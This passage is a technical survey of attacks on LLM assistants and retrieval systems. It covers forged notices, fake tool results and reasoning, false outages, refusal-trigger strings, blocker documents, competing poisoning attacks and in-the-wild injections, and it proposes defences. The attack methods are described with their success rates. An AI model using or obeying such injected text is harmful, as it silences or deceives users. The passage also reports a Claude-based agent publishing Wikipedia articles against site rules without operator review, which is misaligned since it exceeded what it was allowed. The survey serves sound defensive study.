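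Fake authority tags failed against one of the agents that Shapira and colleagues attacked, but forged administrator notices often worked in MURMUR. The MURMUR result is the closest to Ben's case because the victim is another user of the same agent. But the attacker used the notice to make the agent do something extra while serving that user, not to present the user's request as closed.

### Invented tool results and dialogue turns

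Ben could also invent events that would close a request. He might write a fake reply in which the courier says Ana's phone arrived yesterday, or a fake message in which Carla thanks the assistant and says she has found a repair shop. The model might then give Ana the false date without looking anything up, and treat Carla's request as closed.

The program can detect both fabrications from its own records. It runs every tool call itself, so a result without a matching call must be false. It also records which account sent each message, so it can tell that Ben wrote the words attributed to Carla. These checks only work if the program uses those records, because Ben's version and the genuine one reach the model as the same kind of text.

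The strongest evidence for this form comes from attacks that forge the reasoning some models write out before they answer. PIAtlas classes this as a fabricated conversation turn. Ye and colleagues hid a fake user command in a web page, telling an agent to upload a secret file. Most models obeyed in 0 to 2 percent of cases, and gpt-oss-20b in 26 percent. When the researchers added forged reasoning that justified the upload, the rates rose to between 56 and 70 percent.

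In a related test, Ye and colleagues used forged reasoning to get chat models to answer harmful questions, and its style mattered much more than its logic. Rewording the same argument in a different style cut the success rate from 61 to 10 percent. Replacing a plausible argument with an absurd one, such as permission based on the colour of the user's shirt, made almost no difference (60 against 63 percent). This suggests that the models treated the forged reasoning as their own earlier conclusion and did not re-examine it.

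If so, imitating the assistant's own notes to show that it has already dealt with Ana and Carla might work better than an announcement from an administrator. Ye and colleagues did not test that. Their attacks made models do things they should have refused, whereas Ben wants the assistant to skip requests it should carry out.

### False outages

A false outage makes a task look impossible instead of finished. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), another paper about a detector, describes two versions taken from *PIArena*. In an *infrastructure failure* attack, the model reports a malfunction, such as a memory error or an unreachable database. In an *access denial* attack, it refuses the request, claiming that the user has exceeded a quota, let a subscription expire or failed to pay a bill. Carla would probably blame the retailer for such a message and try again later.

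In Wang and colleagues' examples, the attacker instructs the model to make the false report. One instruction tells it to return a build-failure message before writing any code. The attack can work even if the model doesn't treat the failure as real, because only the user has to be deceived. Ben could try to mislead the model too, by pasting in a fake error from the courier's database. If this worked, the model would be acting in good faith when it told Ana that it couldn't find her parcel. The success rates in both papers are for instructions written to achieve the attacker's goal, so they may not apply to a fake error that contains no instruction.

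Neither paper reports separate results for the two kinds of false report. They make up half of the attacks, and phishing links and advertisements make up the other half. That is enough to set limits. If $A$ is the overall ASR and $x$ is the ASR for the false reports, then

$$\max(0,\, 2A - 1) \;\le\; x \;\le\; \min(1,\, 2A)$$

The lower limit applies if every phishing and advertising attack worked, and the upper limit if as few of them worked as possible. Similarly, if attacks lower the share of correct answers by $D$, then at most a fraction $2D$ of the users who faced false reports lost a correct answer because of them.

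The first two columns below show *PIArena* results on a reading-comprehension dataset, and the last two show the limits that follow from them. All figures are percentages. Without an attack, all five models answered every question correctly.

| Model | ASR, all attacks | Correct answers under attack | ASR, false reports | Correct answers lost to false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 | 57 | 84–100 | at most 86 |
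| Gemini 3 Flash | 88 | 64 | 76–100 | at most 72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 65 | 66–100 | at most 70 |
| GPT-5 | 70 | 81 | 40–100 | at most 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31 | 97 | 0–62 | at most 6 |

False reports therefore worked on Gemini 3 Pro at least two thirds of the time and on GPT-5 at least 40 percent of the time. The user could still get the right answer when an attack succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the attacker's instruction in 31 percent of cases but answered 97 percent of the questions correctly, so when it followed the attacker, it usually answered the user's question too. For Ben's purpose, the last column matters more than the attack success rate (ASR). All five models are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

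Success also depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B long government reports or sets of news articles to summarise, the malicious instructions alone had an overall ASR of 86 percent on the reports and 81 percent on the articles, so false reports must have worked in at least 72 and 62 percent of cases, respectively. On three datasets that asked for a specific answer or passage, the overall ASR was only 11 to 13 percent, so false reports worked in at most 26 percent of cases. The gap may arise because a summary has to draw on the whole text, including the attacker's part. These figures are not independent of those in *PIArena*, since the attacks are the same.

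The program can check a reported outage against its log, because a real outage normally leaves a failed call there. If the assistant tells Ana that the courier's database is down, but the log shows a successful lookup or no lookup, the program should hold back the answer and try again. The retailer also has its own records of quotas and unpaid bills, so it doesn't need to rely on the model for those either.

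### When one customer closes the other two requests

Suppose Ben asks for his receipt and adds a forged update that marks requests 1 and 3 as closed. The program joins the requests in the usual order, so the update is between Ana's request and Carla's when the model starts to write.

The agent starts with Ana's request. If it ignores the update, it looks up her parcel and answers. If it accepts the update, it makes no tool call, and either skips her or writes that her request has been resolved. It then sends Ben his receipt. When it reaches Carla's request, its context contains the update and perhaps also its own statement that Ana's request is closed. Carla is therefore probably less likely to get an answer if Ana didn't get one.

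We can't estimate Ben's chances directly from the success rates above. He asks for less than most of those attackers did, because the assistant can keep to the retailer's instructions and only has to leave something out. But he has to get rid of two requests, and Carla's question, which follows his update, is evidence against it. A direct test would compare how often Ana and Carla get usable answers when Ben's message contains the update and when it contains harmless text of the same length.

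The messages customers receive depend on how the program splits the model's output. If the model returns only an answer numbered 2, the program can count the answers and find that two are missing. If the model also omits the number, a program that assigns answers by order could send Ben's receipt to Ana. If the model writes "resolved" under 1 and 3, the count is correct, but Ana and Carla each get a false message. To catch this, the program could require a status field with every answer and reject "closed" for any request still open in its own records.

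A request can go unanswered even when no one has attacked the model. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put two harmless exam questions into one prompt. Llama 3 refused 0.5 percent of the first questions and 4 percent of the second. After StruQ, a form of training against prompt injection, it refused 6 percent of the first and 90 percent of the second. A retailer that used such a model to protect Carla from Ben could lose her request even if Ben did nothing to interfere. Whatever the cause, the program should put an unanswered request back in the queue and process it without Ben's message in the input.

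## Text that makes the model refuse the whole input

Ben can use a false status message to silence Ana and Carla and still get his receipt. A *refusal trigger* is text that makes a model, or a filter around it, decline or stop processing the input that contains it, so if Ben uses one, he usually loses his own answer too.

### How one segment stops every answer

Many services run a safety filter alongside the model. This is a separate classifier that checks the input, and sometimes the output, for dangerous content. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, write such a filter as a function $f$ that returns 1 for an unsafe request and 0 for a safe one. For the retailer's batch, it calculates a single value:

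$$f(\text{Prefix} \,\|\, q_1 \,\|\, q_2 \,\|\, q_3)$$

If the filter returns 1, nobody gets an answer. It can't return 1 for Ben and 0 for the other two, because the program sent their questions as one request. A model that refuses on its own could decline Ben's part and answer the rest, but in BatchSafeBench most models sometimes refused the whole batch when the attacker's instruction contained hate speech.

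According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the safety checks on Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and memory, so dangerous text can cause a block even if the user didn't type it.

A refusal may give the program very little information about what happened. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when a filter stops Claude, the program gets a normal response with a success code and a stop reason of "refusal". A program that checks only for errors will therefore miss the refusal. The response may include the beginning of an answer. It also names a policy area, such as cybersecurity, but doesn't identify which segment of the input triggered the filter. Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), treats a refusal as ordinary output by default, and its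 agents stop there unless the tester has told them to retry.

Three kinds of text can make a model refuse its whole input. A developer may reserve a string that always causes a refusal, so that its customers can test their programs. Other text triggers a safety filter because it looks dangerous. A document can also lead the model to conclude that it can't answer. The program then gets an ordinary reply with no useful content and no stop signal.

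### Anthropic's test string

A company that builds on Claude needs to know what its program will do if an answer breaks off halfway. Testing this with a prompt that violates Anthropic's policies is awkward and unreliable. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, reports that Anthropic instead published a string that made its models, from Claude 4 onwards, refuse every time.

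Anyone who could get the string into a customer's message, a retrieved document or a tool's output could also stop Claude from responding. The attacker didn't need to persuade the model or search for effective wording, because Anthropic had published the string in its documentation.

In a group chat, one message from Ben containing the test string could make the model refuse every later call, because the agent rereads the whole transcript at each turn. The refusals would continue until someone removed the message or cleared the history. The test string was meant to work every time, whereas a planted rule of the kind Patlan and colleagues studied has to influence the model again in each task and sometimes fails.

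Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched this behaviour by May 2026, so the string no longer stops Claude. After a genuine refusal, Claude will still keep refusing, so Anthropic tells developers to reset the conversation.

### The agent that could not read its talk page

In March 2026 the string stopped Tom, an agent built on Claude that had been writing Wikipedia articles. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that volunteers recognised the articles as AI-generated and flagged them on March 6. The agent then admitted on its user page that it was an AI. Wikipedia forbids using AI to write articles from scratch. In its blog post *The Interrogation* (clawtom, 2026), the agent acknowledged that its human operator had not reviewed the edits before they went live, and wrote that an editor had posted the string twice on its talk page, where Wikipedia users leave messages for one another.

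A second post, clawtom's *The Refusal String Attack*, describes what happened next. Each time a scheduled program fetched the talk page, the agent's session ended without an error message. The logs showed only violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which suggested that the agent itself was doing something wrong. Removing Wikipedia from its goals didn't help, probably because the string was already in the context saved from earlier runs. By the agent's account, it took twelve hours to find the cause. The operator then changed the code to replace the string before it reached the model, and cleared the saved context.

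The editors had good reason to want the agent gone, because it had broken a rule that protects volunteers from checking large amounts of machine-written text. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* presents the case as part of a wider struggle against such material. But the string that kept the agent off Wikipedia also disrupted its other work, even after the operator had removed the Wikipedia task.

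Some site owners used the string to block Claude. The blogger Aphyr added it to every page of a personal site after receiving a lot of spam written by language models. Claude then paused the chat when asked about the site. The string did not always work, because Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the current one. In Aphyr's tests, Claude also ignored the string unless the page marked it up as computer code.

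A site owner is entitled to refuse automated visitors, and the string worked without the cooperation of the people who ran them. But it affected a person who wanted Claude to summarise one of Aphyr's posts the same way it affected a spammer using Claude, and it had no effect on spammers who used other companies' models.

Criminals could use the same method to protect themselves. Frichette cites malware that contained the string, presumably to stop analysts from examining it with Claude.

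### Text that trips a safety filter

An attacker without a reserved string can use text that a filter mistakes for a dangerous request. Zhang, Xiong and Mao searched for short text that would make filters reject harmless prompts, including general questions, programming tasks and maths problems. They began with a harmful request and changed it step by step, favouring versions that were shorter and less obviously harmful but still set off the filter. When they had access to the filter's parameters, they used the gradient method GCG to choose the changes. Otherwise, they replaced, deleted or swapped words and watched the responses.

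This table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each safeguard rejected. The three versions of Llama Guard are separate filters, while the two GPT models refused without one.

| Safeguard | Attacker's access | Text at the end | Text at the start | Text in a random place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Parameters | 96.3 | 68.0 | 53.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Parameters | 97.2 | 92.3 | 79.6 |
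| Llama Guard 3 | Parameters | 98.8 | 94.4 | 83.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Responses only | 85.1 | 86.6 | 51.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Responses only | 52.7 | 28.7 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o | Responses only | 15.5 | 12.7 | 12.0 |

Thirty characters of ordinary English words made Llama Guard 3 reject 97.4 percent of prompts. Each new version of Llama Guard was easier to trigger by mistake, perhaps because its developers focused on catching more harmful requests.

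GPT-4o did much better. Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest that reasoning protects a model from meaningless text, but GPT-4o does not normally write out its reasoning before it answers. The comparison also mixes separate filters with models that refuse inputs themselves, so it can't establish the cause.

In the main scenario, the attacker has altered a template on the victim's computer. Ben would add his text through a request of his own, but the filter would receive much the same input, a harmless question joined to text that looks dangerous. The last column fits his case best because he can't choose where his text appears in the batch. He would also have to overcome more surrounding text, and the attack worked less well on long prompts than on short ones.

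These results are from 2024 and 2025, and filters have changed since, but false alarms are still a problem. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the safeguards cautiously and reported that they triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. Rates could be far higher on particular subjects. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to an older model, which happened every time in one benchmark. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch, including many that were almost certainly harmless. In August, a retrained classifier cut the number of biology requests sent to another model by about 85 percent.

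Carla could therefore stop the batch by accident, for instance by asking a health question that the filter wrongly flags. A larger batch makes this more likely, as it does with malicious queries.

Attackers can also use a model's safety training to make it refuse. Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, attacked systems that use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a program finds documents related to a user's question and gives the model both the question and the documents. They planted documents that began with text resembling the user's question, so that the program would retrieve them, and then contained a plainly harmful request. Models often ignored this request and answered the original question from the other documents, so the researchers added sentences telling the model to concentrate on the harmful request. The attack therefore relied on the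 model accepting the harmful request as the question to answer and then refusing to answer it.

When the attacker knew nothing about the retrieval model, 65 to 97 percent of HotpotQA questions went unanswered across eight models, compared with 25 to 69 percent on Natural Questions and 25 to 65 percent on MS-MARCO. Even before the attack, the system had failed to answer 43 percent of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 13 percent in each of the other datasets. Suo and colleagues excluded those questions, but the remaining HotpotQA questions may have been close to unanswerable already. Trouble retrieving the planted text explains little of the gap between datasets. The researchers also counted "I don't know" as a success, so not every success was a safety refusal.

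When the attacker knew which retrieval model the system used, a single planted document could affect several similar questions. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models could behave differently.

### Documents that persuade the model it cannot answer

*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) uses the term *blocker document* for a document that prevents an answer. The systems tested retrieved five documents per question, and the attacker could add only one to the database. The blocker consisted of the question and 50 other tokens. Including the question got the blocker retrieved more than 97 percent of the time.

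The researchers found these tokens without access to the model's parameters. They chose a target refusal, such as a reply that the documents contain too little information, then replaced one token at random in 32 different ways and asked the system the question each time. They kept the version whose response was closest in meaning to the target and repeated the process for up to 1,000 rounds. The blocker contains no instruction, so training a model to ignore instructions in documents doesn't necessarily stop it.

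A question counted as jammed if the system answered it before the blocker was added to the database but not afterwards. With 100 questions from each of two datasets, the share jammed ranged from 28 to 73 percent, depending on the model, dataset, retrieval method and type of refusal. The other four documents usually still contained material for an answer. Shafran and colleagues checked that the blocker's content caused the failure, not just the loss of the document it displaced.

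A plain order to ignore the other documents and reply that there was too little information worked even better on some models, with success rates of up to 90 percent. Most of the models were less likely to obey an order to refuse on grounds of safety or accuracy. StruQ, the training against prompt injection that made Llama 3 skip harmless second questions, cut the plain order's success rate on Mistral 7B from 70 to 20 percent. The rate for optimised blockers rose from 35 to 50 percent, but the test had only 20 questions, so the rise could be chance. SecAlign, a later form of training, reduced both rates to 5 percent or less.

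Blockers optimised on one small model rarely worked on another, and they jammed at most 13 percent of questions on larger models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Blockers also succeeded less often when more documents were retrieved. Going from three documents to ten cut the success rate from 72 to 26 percent with Vicuna 7B, but only from 60 to 51 percent with Llama 2 7B.

Blockers were also easy to recognise, because the optimised part was gibberish. *Perplexity*, a measure of how unnatural a text is, averaged 291 for the blockers and 16 for ordinary documents. A newer attack, from *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), avoids this weakness by having a language model write fluent documents that invent conflicts between sources or cast doubt on what anyone can know about the question. Instead of refusing, a model that reads such a document discusses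 the subject at length without committing to an answer.

The researchers call this a *soft failure*. A second model scored each answer for usefulness, and the search kept the documents that lowered the score to a chosen range. Across three datasets and three small models, 80 to 98 percent of answers fell into that range, and fewer than 15 percent were outright refusals. On one dataset, perplexity was almost no better than guessing at separating these documents from ordinary ones. Retrieving ten documents instead of four didn't help either.

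The same score guided the search and decided whether an attack had succeeded. This could overstate the attacks' success, although checks with human raters and other scoring models supported the score. The main tests used Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are several years old. The weakness may be hard to remove entirely, because a model should hedge when its sources really conflict.

In the review setting, Ben could write that every test of a rival's repairs has reached a different result. Shoppers would then read in the retailer's summary that opinions vary, and the summary would look normal. Each of these experiments had one attacker, and none of the other documents was written to keep the answer clear.

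### When a refusal is worth losing an answer

Ben has to decide whether silencing the others is worth his own receipt. Let $L$ be what he gains if both of them go unanswered, and $v$ the value of his own answer. Suppose a refusal trigger works with probability $p$ and a false notice that closes both requests works with probability $q$. If failure costs him nothing, the trigger is the better choice when

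$$p\,(L - v) > q\,L$$

If silencing the others is worth 20 to him, his receipt is worth 5 and the false notice works 40 percent of the time, the trigger has to work more than 53 percent of the time to be the better choice. It is never the better choice if he values his receipt more than their silence. But if he opened a new account and asked a question he doesn't care about, the receipt's value $v$ is zero, and the better method is whichever works more often. He could also send a genuine request later in a different batch.

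An attacker who only contributes a document doesn't need the model to answer. Shafran and colleagues give the examples of a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of a summary, a person who wants to hide a criminal record, and an employee who wants to suppress customer complaints. A failure to answer suits all three, and it attracts less suspicion than a false answer because there is no claim to check.

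Some people want the model to refuse so that it won't judge them. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Olejnik describes a system that asks a model to assess a design document or source code and decide which checks to run. If text in the document stops the model at once, no checks run, and the record can look like a normal completion. Frichette describes a similar case in which customers stop their own sessions to escape an automated compliance check. If the program approves whatever it hasn't rejected, those customers are approved without being checked.

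An attacker's options change when a program automatically retries refused requests on another model. In Anthropic's apps, a request that Fable 5 declines normally goes to a less capable model, which then stays selected for the rest of the conversation. In a shared conversation, Ben might not be able to keep Carla from getting an answer, but he could influence which model answers her.

### Recovering the other answers

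The easiest precaution is to remove known triggers before the program assembles the input. Tom's operator did this with the test string, and clawtom describes a check that replaces the string in every web result before the model reads it. This works well for a fixed string, but it offers little protection against text optimised to look harmless and none against a fluent document that casts doubt on everything.

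After a refusal, the program should remove the text that caused it from the history. Clearing the entire conversation is simpler, but in a support channel it would also delete Ana's and Carla's unanswered questions. Removing only the latest message may not be enough, because the trigger could be in a tool's result or a stored memory. Sending the same input again usually leads to another refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* recommends trying a different Claude model, which can usually answer. That is a sensible first step for a false alarm, although the second model may have its own filters.

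If the retry also fails, the program can look for the cause by splitting the input. With three customers, it can send each request separately. Ana and Carla then get their answers, and only Ben goes without one. In the formula above, $L$ falls to roughly zero, so Ben has no reason to send the trigger.

With a larger batch, it is quicker to divide the requests into halves. Suppose one request in a batch of eight contains a trigger. The program sends two groups of four. One group gets its answers, and the program splits the other into pairs, then splits the pair that fails into single requests. This takes six calls instead of eight, and seven customers have their answers by the end. In general, for a single trigger and a batch size that is a power of two, the number of calls is

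$$2 \log_2 n$$

so a batch of 64 takes 12 calls. The method loses its advantage if there are many triggers. If all eight requests contained one, it would take 14 calls, and eight separate ones would have been cheaper.

The search assumes that one piece of text causes the refusal on its own, every time. Some refusals come from a combination of segments, or from a filter that was close to its threshold. If every part then passes, everyone gets an answer, and the retailer doesn't need to know the cause. For a summary of reviews, the program also has to run the task again on everything except the review it identified.

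Blocker documents need a different test, because they produce no stop signal. The program could have a second model check whether the reply answers the question. If the reply doesn't, the program can leave out one retrieved document at a time and check whether an answer appears. Five documents would require five more calls. The check will also flag questions that the database can't answer, and the extra calls will be wasted on those.

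An attacker can use the retries to run up costs. Anthropic charges for some refusals even when the model has written nothing, including those caused by its biology filter. A retailer could limit retries per account and separately send requests from accounts that repeatedly trigger refusals, but it shouldn't treat one refusal as proof of an attack, since the customer may only have asked about a medicine.

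If every retry fails, the program should record that the task is unfinished. Olejnik suggests marking a stopped audit as "assessment incomplete" and completing it another way. Carla's request could likewise go to a staff member.

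## What happens when several attackers want different outcomes

*Competing attacks* are attacks by several parties who want different outcomes from the same input or question. For example, when a shopper asks an assistant where to get a cracked screen repaired, Ben and the shop next door want different answers, and both can publish text for the assistant to read.

Success rates from tests with one attacker don't directly apply when several attackers want different outcomes. A text optimised with *ObliInjection* controlled a summary of 100 reviews 99 percent of the time. If two reviews contained such texts and the summary could follow only one of them, at least one attacker would succeed no more than half the time. Researchers have to test the attacks together to find out which one.

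### Seven ways to plant a wrong answer

*PoisonArena* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested attackers who wanted different outcomes in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). For each question, the system retrieved the five documents that matched it best. Each attacker could add five documents to the collection, but couldn't change or delete existing ones and didn't know what the others were adding.

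The researchers took 100 questions from each of two public datasets, excluding those with few plausible answers, such as yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o wrote eight wrong answers to each question, and the researchers checked by hand that these were about equally convincing. For example, if the question is who runs OpenAI, one attacker might plant documents that name Elon Musk while another plants documents that name Tim Cook.

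These attackers plant claims, not necessarily commands. Ben, for example, could publish a web page stating that his shop is the only one in town that fits original screens. As with blocker documents, training a model to ignore instructions doesn't directly help.

Each planted document has a *trigger*, which gets it retrieved, and a passage that supports the wrong answer. The seven methods differ mainly in their triggers:

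- *GASLITE* tunes the trigger so that the retrieval model's numerical representation of the document comes close to that of the question.
- *PoisonedRAG* relies on wording that overlaps with the question. Its white-box version also uses the retrieval model's parameters, and its black-box version does not.
- *AdvDecoding* generates readable text that also ranks highly.
- *CorpusPoison* uses a string of gibberish. Its inventors only wanted to get documents retrieved, so Chen and colleagues attached the wrong answer to it.
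- *ContentPoison* repeatedly queries the language model while it builds its documents. This takes so much computing time that Chen and colleagues tested it on only 20 questions.
- *GARAG* makes small changes to existing documents, such as typing errors. It does not aim at a particular wrong answer, so its results are hard to compare with the others.

The attack success rate (ASR) for an attacker working alone is the share of questions for which the system gives that attacker's wrong answer. When attackers compete, it is the share of its contests that an attacker wins. If one attacker promotes Musk as the chief executive and another promotes Cook, and the system answers that it is either Musk or Cook, both attackers win.

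### Results alone and in competition

In each round of the main test, between two and seven randomly chosen methods attacked the same question. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on the Natural Questions dataset. The third and fourth columns give the average share of the five retrieved documents that came from the attacker. (The paper reports this as an F1 score, which equals the share here because each attacker plants five documents and the system retrieves five.)

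| Method | ASR alone (%) | ASR in competition (%) | Documents retrieved, alone (%) | Documents retrieved, in competition (%) | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87.2 | 57.7 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 1.6907 |
| PoisonedRAG (white-box) | 84.2 | 12.3 | 97.8 | 17.7 | 0.1126 |
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 73.8 | 7.6 | 97.4 | 10.3 | −0.2269 |
| AdvDecoding | 49.0 | 10.6 | 98.9 | 16.0 | −0.1391 |
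| CorpusPoison | 41.4 | 6.2 | 85.2 | 27.6 | −0.3502 |
| ContentPoison | 36.0 | 0.8 | 45.0 | 0.8 | −0.5301 |
| GARAG | 7.0 | 0.6 | 63.2 | 1.5 | −0.5570 |

Alone, white-box PoisonedRAG was only three percentage points behind GASLITE. In competition it won 12.3 percent of its rounds, while GASLITE won 57.7 percent.

Much of this drop comes from a single opponent, GASLITE. When only GASLITE and PoisonedRAG competed, GASLITE succeeded 86.95 percent of the time and PoisonedRAG 0.05 percent. If every contest size from two to seven methods was equally likely, GASLITE took part in about 69 percent of the rounds that PoisonedRAG entered. Assuming PoisonedRAG won almost none of those, it must have won about 40 percent of the others. An attacker's success rate in competition therefore depends heavily on which other methods are competing.

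The drop in GASLITE's own success rate in the random rounds is harder to explain. In contests between two methods, it succeeded about 87 percent of the time against every opponent, as often as when it was alone. Chen and colleagues also report that it stayed above 80 percent with three and four attackers. Since its documents filled 99.6 percent of the places in the random rounds, the model read almost the same text as it would have without competitors. The lower figure may come from how the researchers ran or scored those rounds. If so, the other methods' rates could also be somewhat too low.

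A passage in the paper appears to give GASLITE a retrieval score of about 0.2 with four attackers, which contradicts the 0.9955 reported for GASLITE in the random rounds. The lower figure probably belongs to white-box PoisonedRAG, which is discussed in the same passage. PoisonedRAG scored 0.1768 in the random rounds and fell behind CorpusPoison, which matches the passage's description.

### Turning wins into scores

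Chen and colleagues summarise the contests with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors by pairwise results. It gives each attacker $A_i$ a score $\theta_i$ and sets the probability that $A_i$ beats $A_j$ to

$$P(A_i \succ A_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

Two attackers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance. For GASLITE and white-box PoisonedRAG, the formula gives

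$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1.6907 - 0.1126)}} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.206} \approx 0.83$$

so GASLITE should win about 83 percent of the contests that one of the two wins and the other loses. In the direct test it won 99.9 percent of them. A difference that large would need a gap of about 7.5 between the scores, and the actual gap is 1.6.

The gap is too small because of the way the researchers calculated the scores. After each round, every winner's score rises and every loser's score falls. For a winner $A_i$ and a loser $A_j$, the change is

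$$\eta\,\bigl(1 - P(A_i \succ A_j)\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. An unexpected win changes the scores a lot, and an expected one changes them little. If one method nearly always wins, its lead keeps growing slowly for a very long time. Chen and colleagues stopped once the order of the methods had stayed the same for a set number of rounds, for example 50, so GASLITE's lead had no time to reach its proper size.

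The scores are therefore good for ranking the methods but not for predicting how often one beats another. In all 21 pairings on Llama 3 8B, the method with the higher score also won more often in the direct test.

That ranking is also close to the one from the single-attacker tests, with only AdvDecoding and black-box PoisonedRAG changing places. Chen and colleagues emphasise that an attack's success without rivals is a poor guide to its success in competition. That is true of success rates, but in this test the single-attacker results predicted the order fairly well.

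The order changed more when the attackers didn't know the exact wording of the question. They prepared their documents using five paraphrases of it, and the researchers tested the documents on five others. White-box PoisonedRAG was the best method when each attacked alone, at 87.4 percent, but fell to 7.3 percent when they competed. The simpler black-box version fell less, from 72.9 to 12.4 percent, and overtook it, perhaps because its triggers depended less on the wording they were prepared for.

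### Getting retrieved and being believed

An attacker in this setting first has to get a document into the five that the retrieval model selects for the language model to read. The attacker then has to get the language model to give the answer they want, despite any competing documents among the five.

In the first contest, AdvDecoding overtook black-box PoisonedRAG because its documents matched the question better. When either attacked alone, it filled nearly all five places, since its documents only had to outmatch ordinary ones. PoisonedRAG had the higher success rate alone because its documents were more convincing. When the two competed, AdvDecoding took 66 percent of the places and PoisonedRAG 34 percent. AdvDecoding then succeeded 39 percent of the time and PoisonedRAG 34 percent. A test with one attacker can't reveal this difference because it doesn't measure how far a document outranks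 the others.

An attacker can also win with fewer documents. CorpusPoison filled 64 percent of the document slots when competing with white-box PoisonedRAG, but the model gave PoisonedRAG's answer 58 percent of the time and CorpusPoison's only 24 percent. How persuasive an attacker's documents are also depends on the model reading them. Vicuna 7B gave black-box PoisonedRAG's answer 59 percent of the time and AdvDecoding's 24 percent, although it received the same mix of documents as Llama 3 8B.

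To measure persuasion apart from retrieval, Chen and colleagues put each method's best document directly into the model's input. GASLITE succeeded 74.2 percent of the time, white-box PoisonedRAG 72.8 percent, black-box PoisonedRAG 61.5 percent and AdvDecoding 41.9 percent. These rates add up to far more than 100 percent, so the researchers must have tested each method on its own, and the model never had to choose between two planted claims. GASLITE and white-box PoisonedRAG were almost equally persuasive, so GASLITE's near-total advantage over PoisonedRAG came almost entirely from retrieval.

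A stronger language model doesn't change the first contest. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the reader, white-box PoisonedRAG fell from 90.0 percent alone to 16.0 percent in competition, and GASLITE fell from 90.6 to 52.2 percent. Better retrieval might make more difference. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, a paper on attacks by a single party, reports that earlier attacks became much less effective when the system reranked the retrieved documents, meaning it reordered them and kept the most relevant. Chen and colleagues' system took the five closest matches without reranking, so GASLITE might not dominate a system that reranks.

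Knowing what a competitor has already planted also helps an attacker. ContentPoison succeeded 10 percent of the time when it and CorpusPoison planted their documents together, never when it went first, and 40 percent of the time when it went second and could adapt. These figures come from only 20 questions. Going second can also take much more computing time. White-box PoisonedRAG normally needed about four and a half minutes of computing per question, but it needed more than an hour if GASLITE had planted its documents first, and it still had almost no chance of winning.

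If Ben and the shop next door competed in this way, the shopper would probably hear from whichever had the better-matched pages. Planting more pages might not help. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of planted documents per attacker from one to five, only GASLITE did better. The others did worse because GASLITE could then fill every place.

### A game with two prompts in one input

In most *PoisonArena* contests, the losing attacker's documents hardly reach the model. Both players' text always reaches the model in Prompt Wars, an online game that its maker describes in the forum post *Cool project*. Each player writes a prompt, and the game joins the two end to end and sends them to a model. The player whose prompt survives better in the output wins.

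The game measures survival by the *longest common subsequence*, the longest series of characters that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. For "screen" and "secret" it is s, c, r, e, with a length of four. A player therefore has to make the model reproduce one prompt and not the other. An opponent can then study the winning text in the output. GPT, Claude and Gemini models have separate arenas because they behave differently.

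Prompt Wars is a clear example of two instructions in direct conflict, with no rule for which should win. It isn't a controlled study, because the players choose their own prompts and improve them over time, and the post gives no win rates by position, length or wording. The score also rewards copying, which isn't the same as obedience. If Ben's instruction made the assistant recommend his shop in its own words, he would achieve his goal but could score badly in the game.

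### Who plants instructions on the web

Experiments can show which attacker would win such a conflict, but not whether one has ever happened. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* offers some evidence on that question. It searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-facing servers, and confirmed 15,387 injected instructions on 11,722 pages.

Site operators put 78.4 percent of the instructions on their own sites. Another 20.1 percent were in material that other people supply, such as job advertisements, and 1.4 percent were in comments and other user posts.

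The most common aim, in 8,894 cases, was to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense. In 4,093 cases the aim was to protect personal or copyrighted material, and in 3,096 it was to expose visitors as AI bots. Only 1,521 cases were attempts to improve someone's reputation, for example by promoting a product, demanding a citation or asking for a positive review. These groups overlap because one instruction can have several aims.

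Some instructions target competitors. On 540 pages, one site told models that the page was the authoritative source on its subject and that they should not trust any other. On 359 pages, another site told models to send the user to a different web address. If two sites on the same subject both claimed to be the only trustworthy source, a model couldn't obey both. The study doesn't report whether any pages conflicted in this way.

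The search probably undercounts sellers' attempts to influence AI systems, because it relied on known phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. It would miss a page that falsely claims to sell the best phone without using any of those phrases. Chen and colleagues point to businesses that already compete by deception elsewhere, including networks of fake locksmiths on Google Maps that compete for emergency calls. These businesses deceive people, but they would have an obvious reason to deceive AI assistants too if customers started asking one for a locksmith.

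### When each seller gains by attacking

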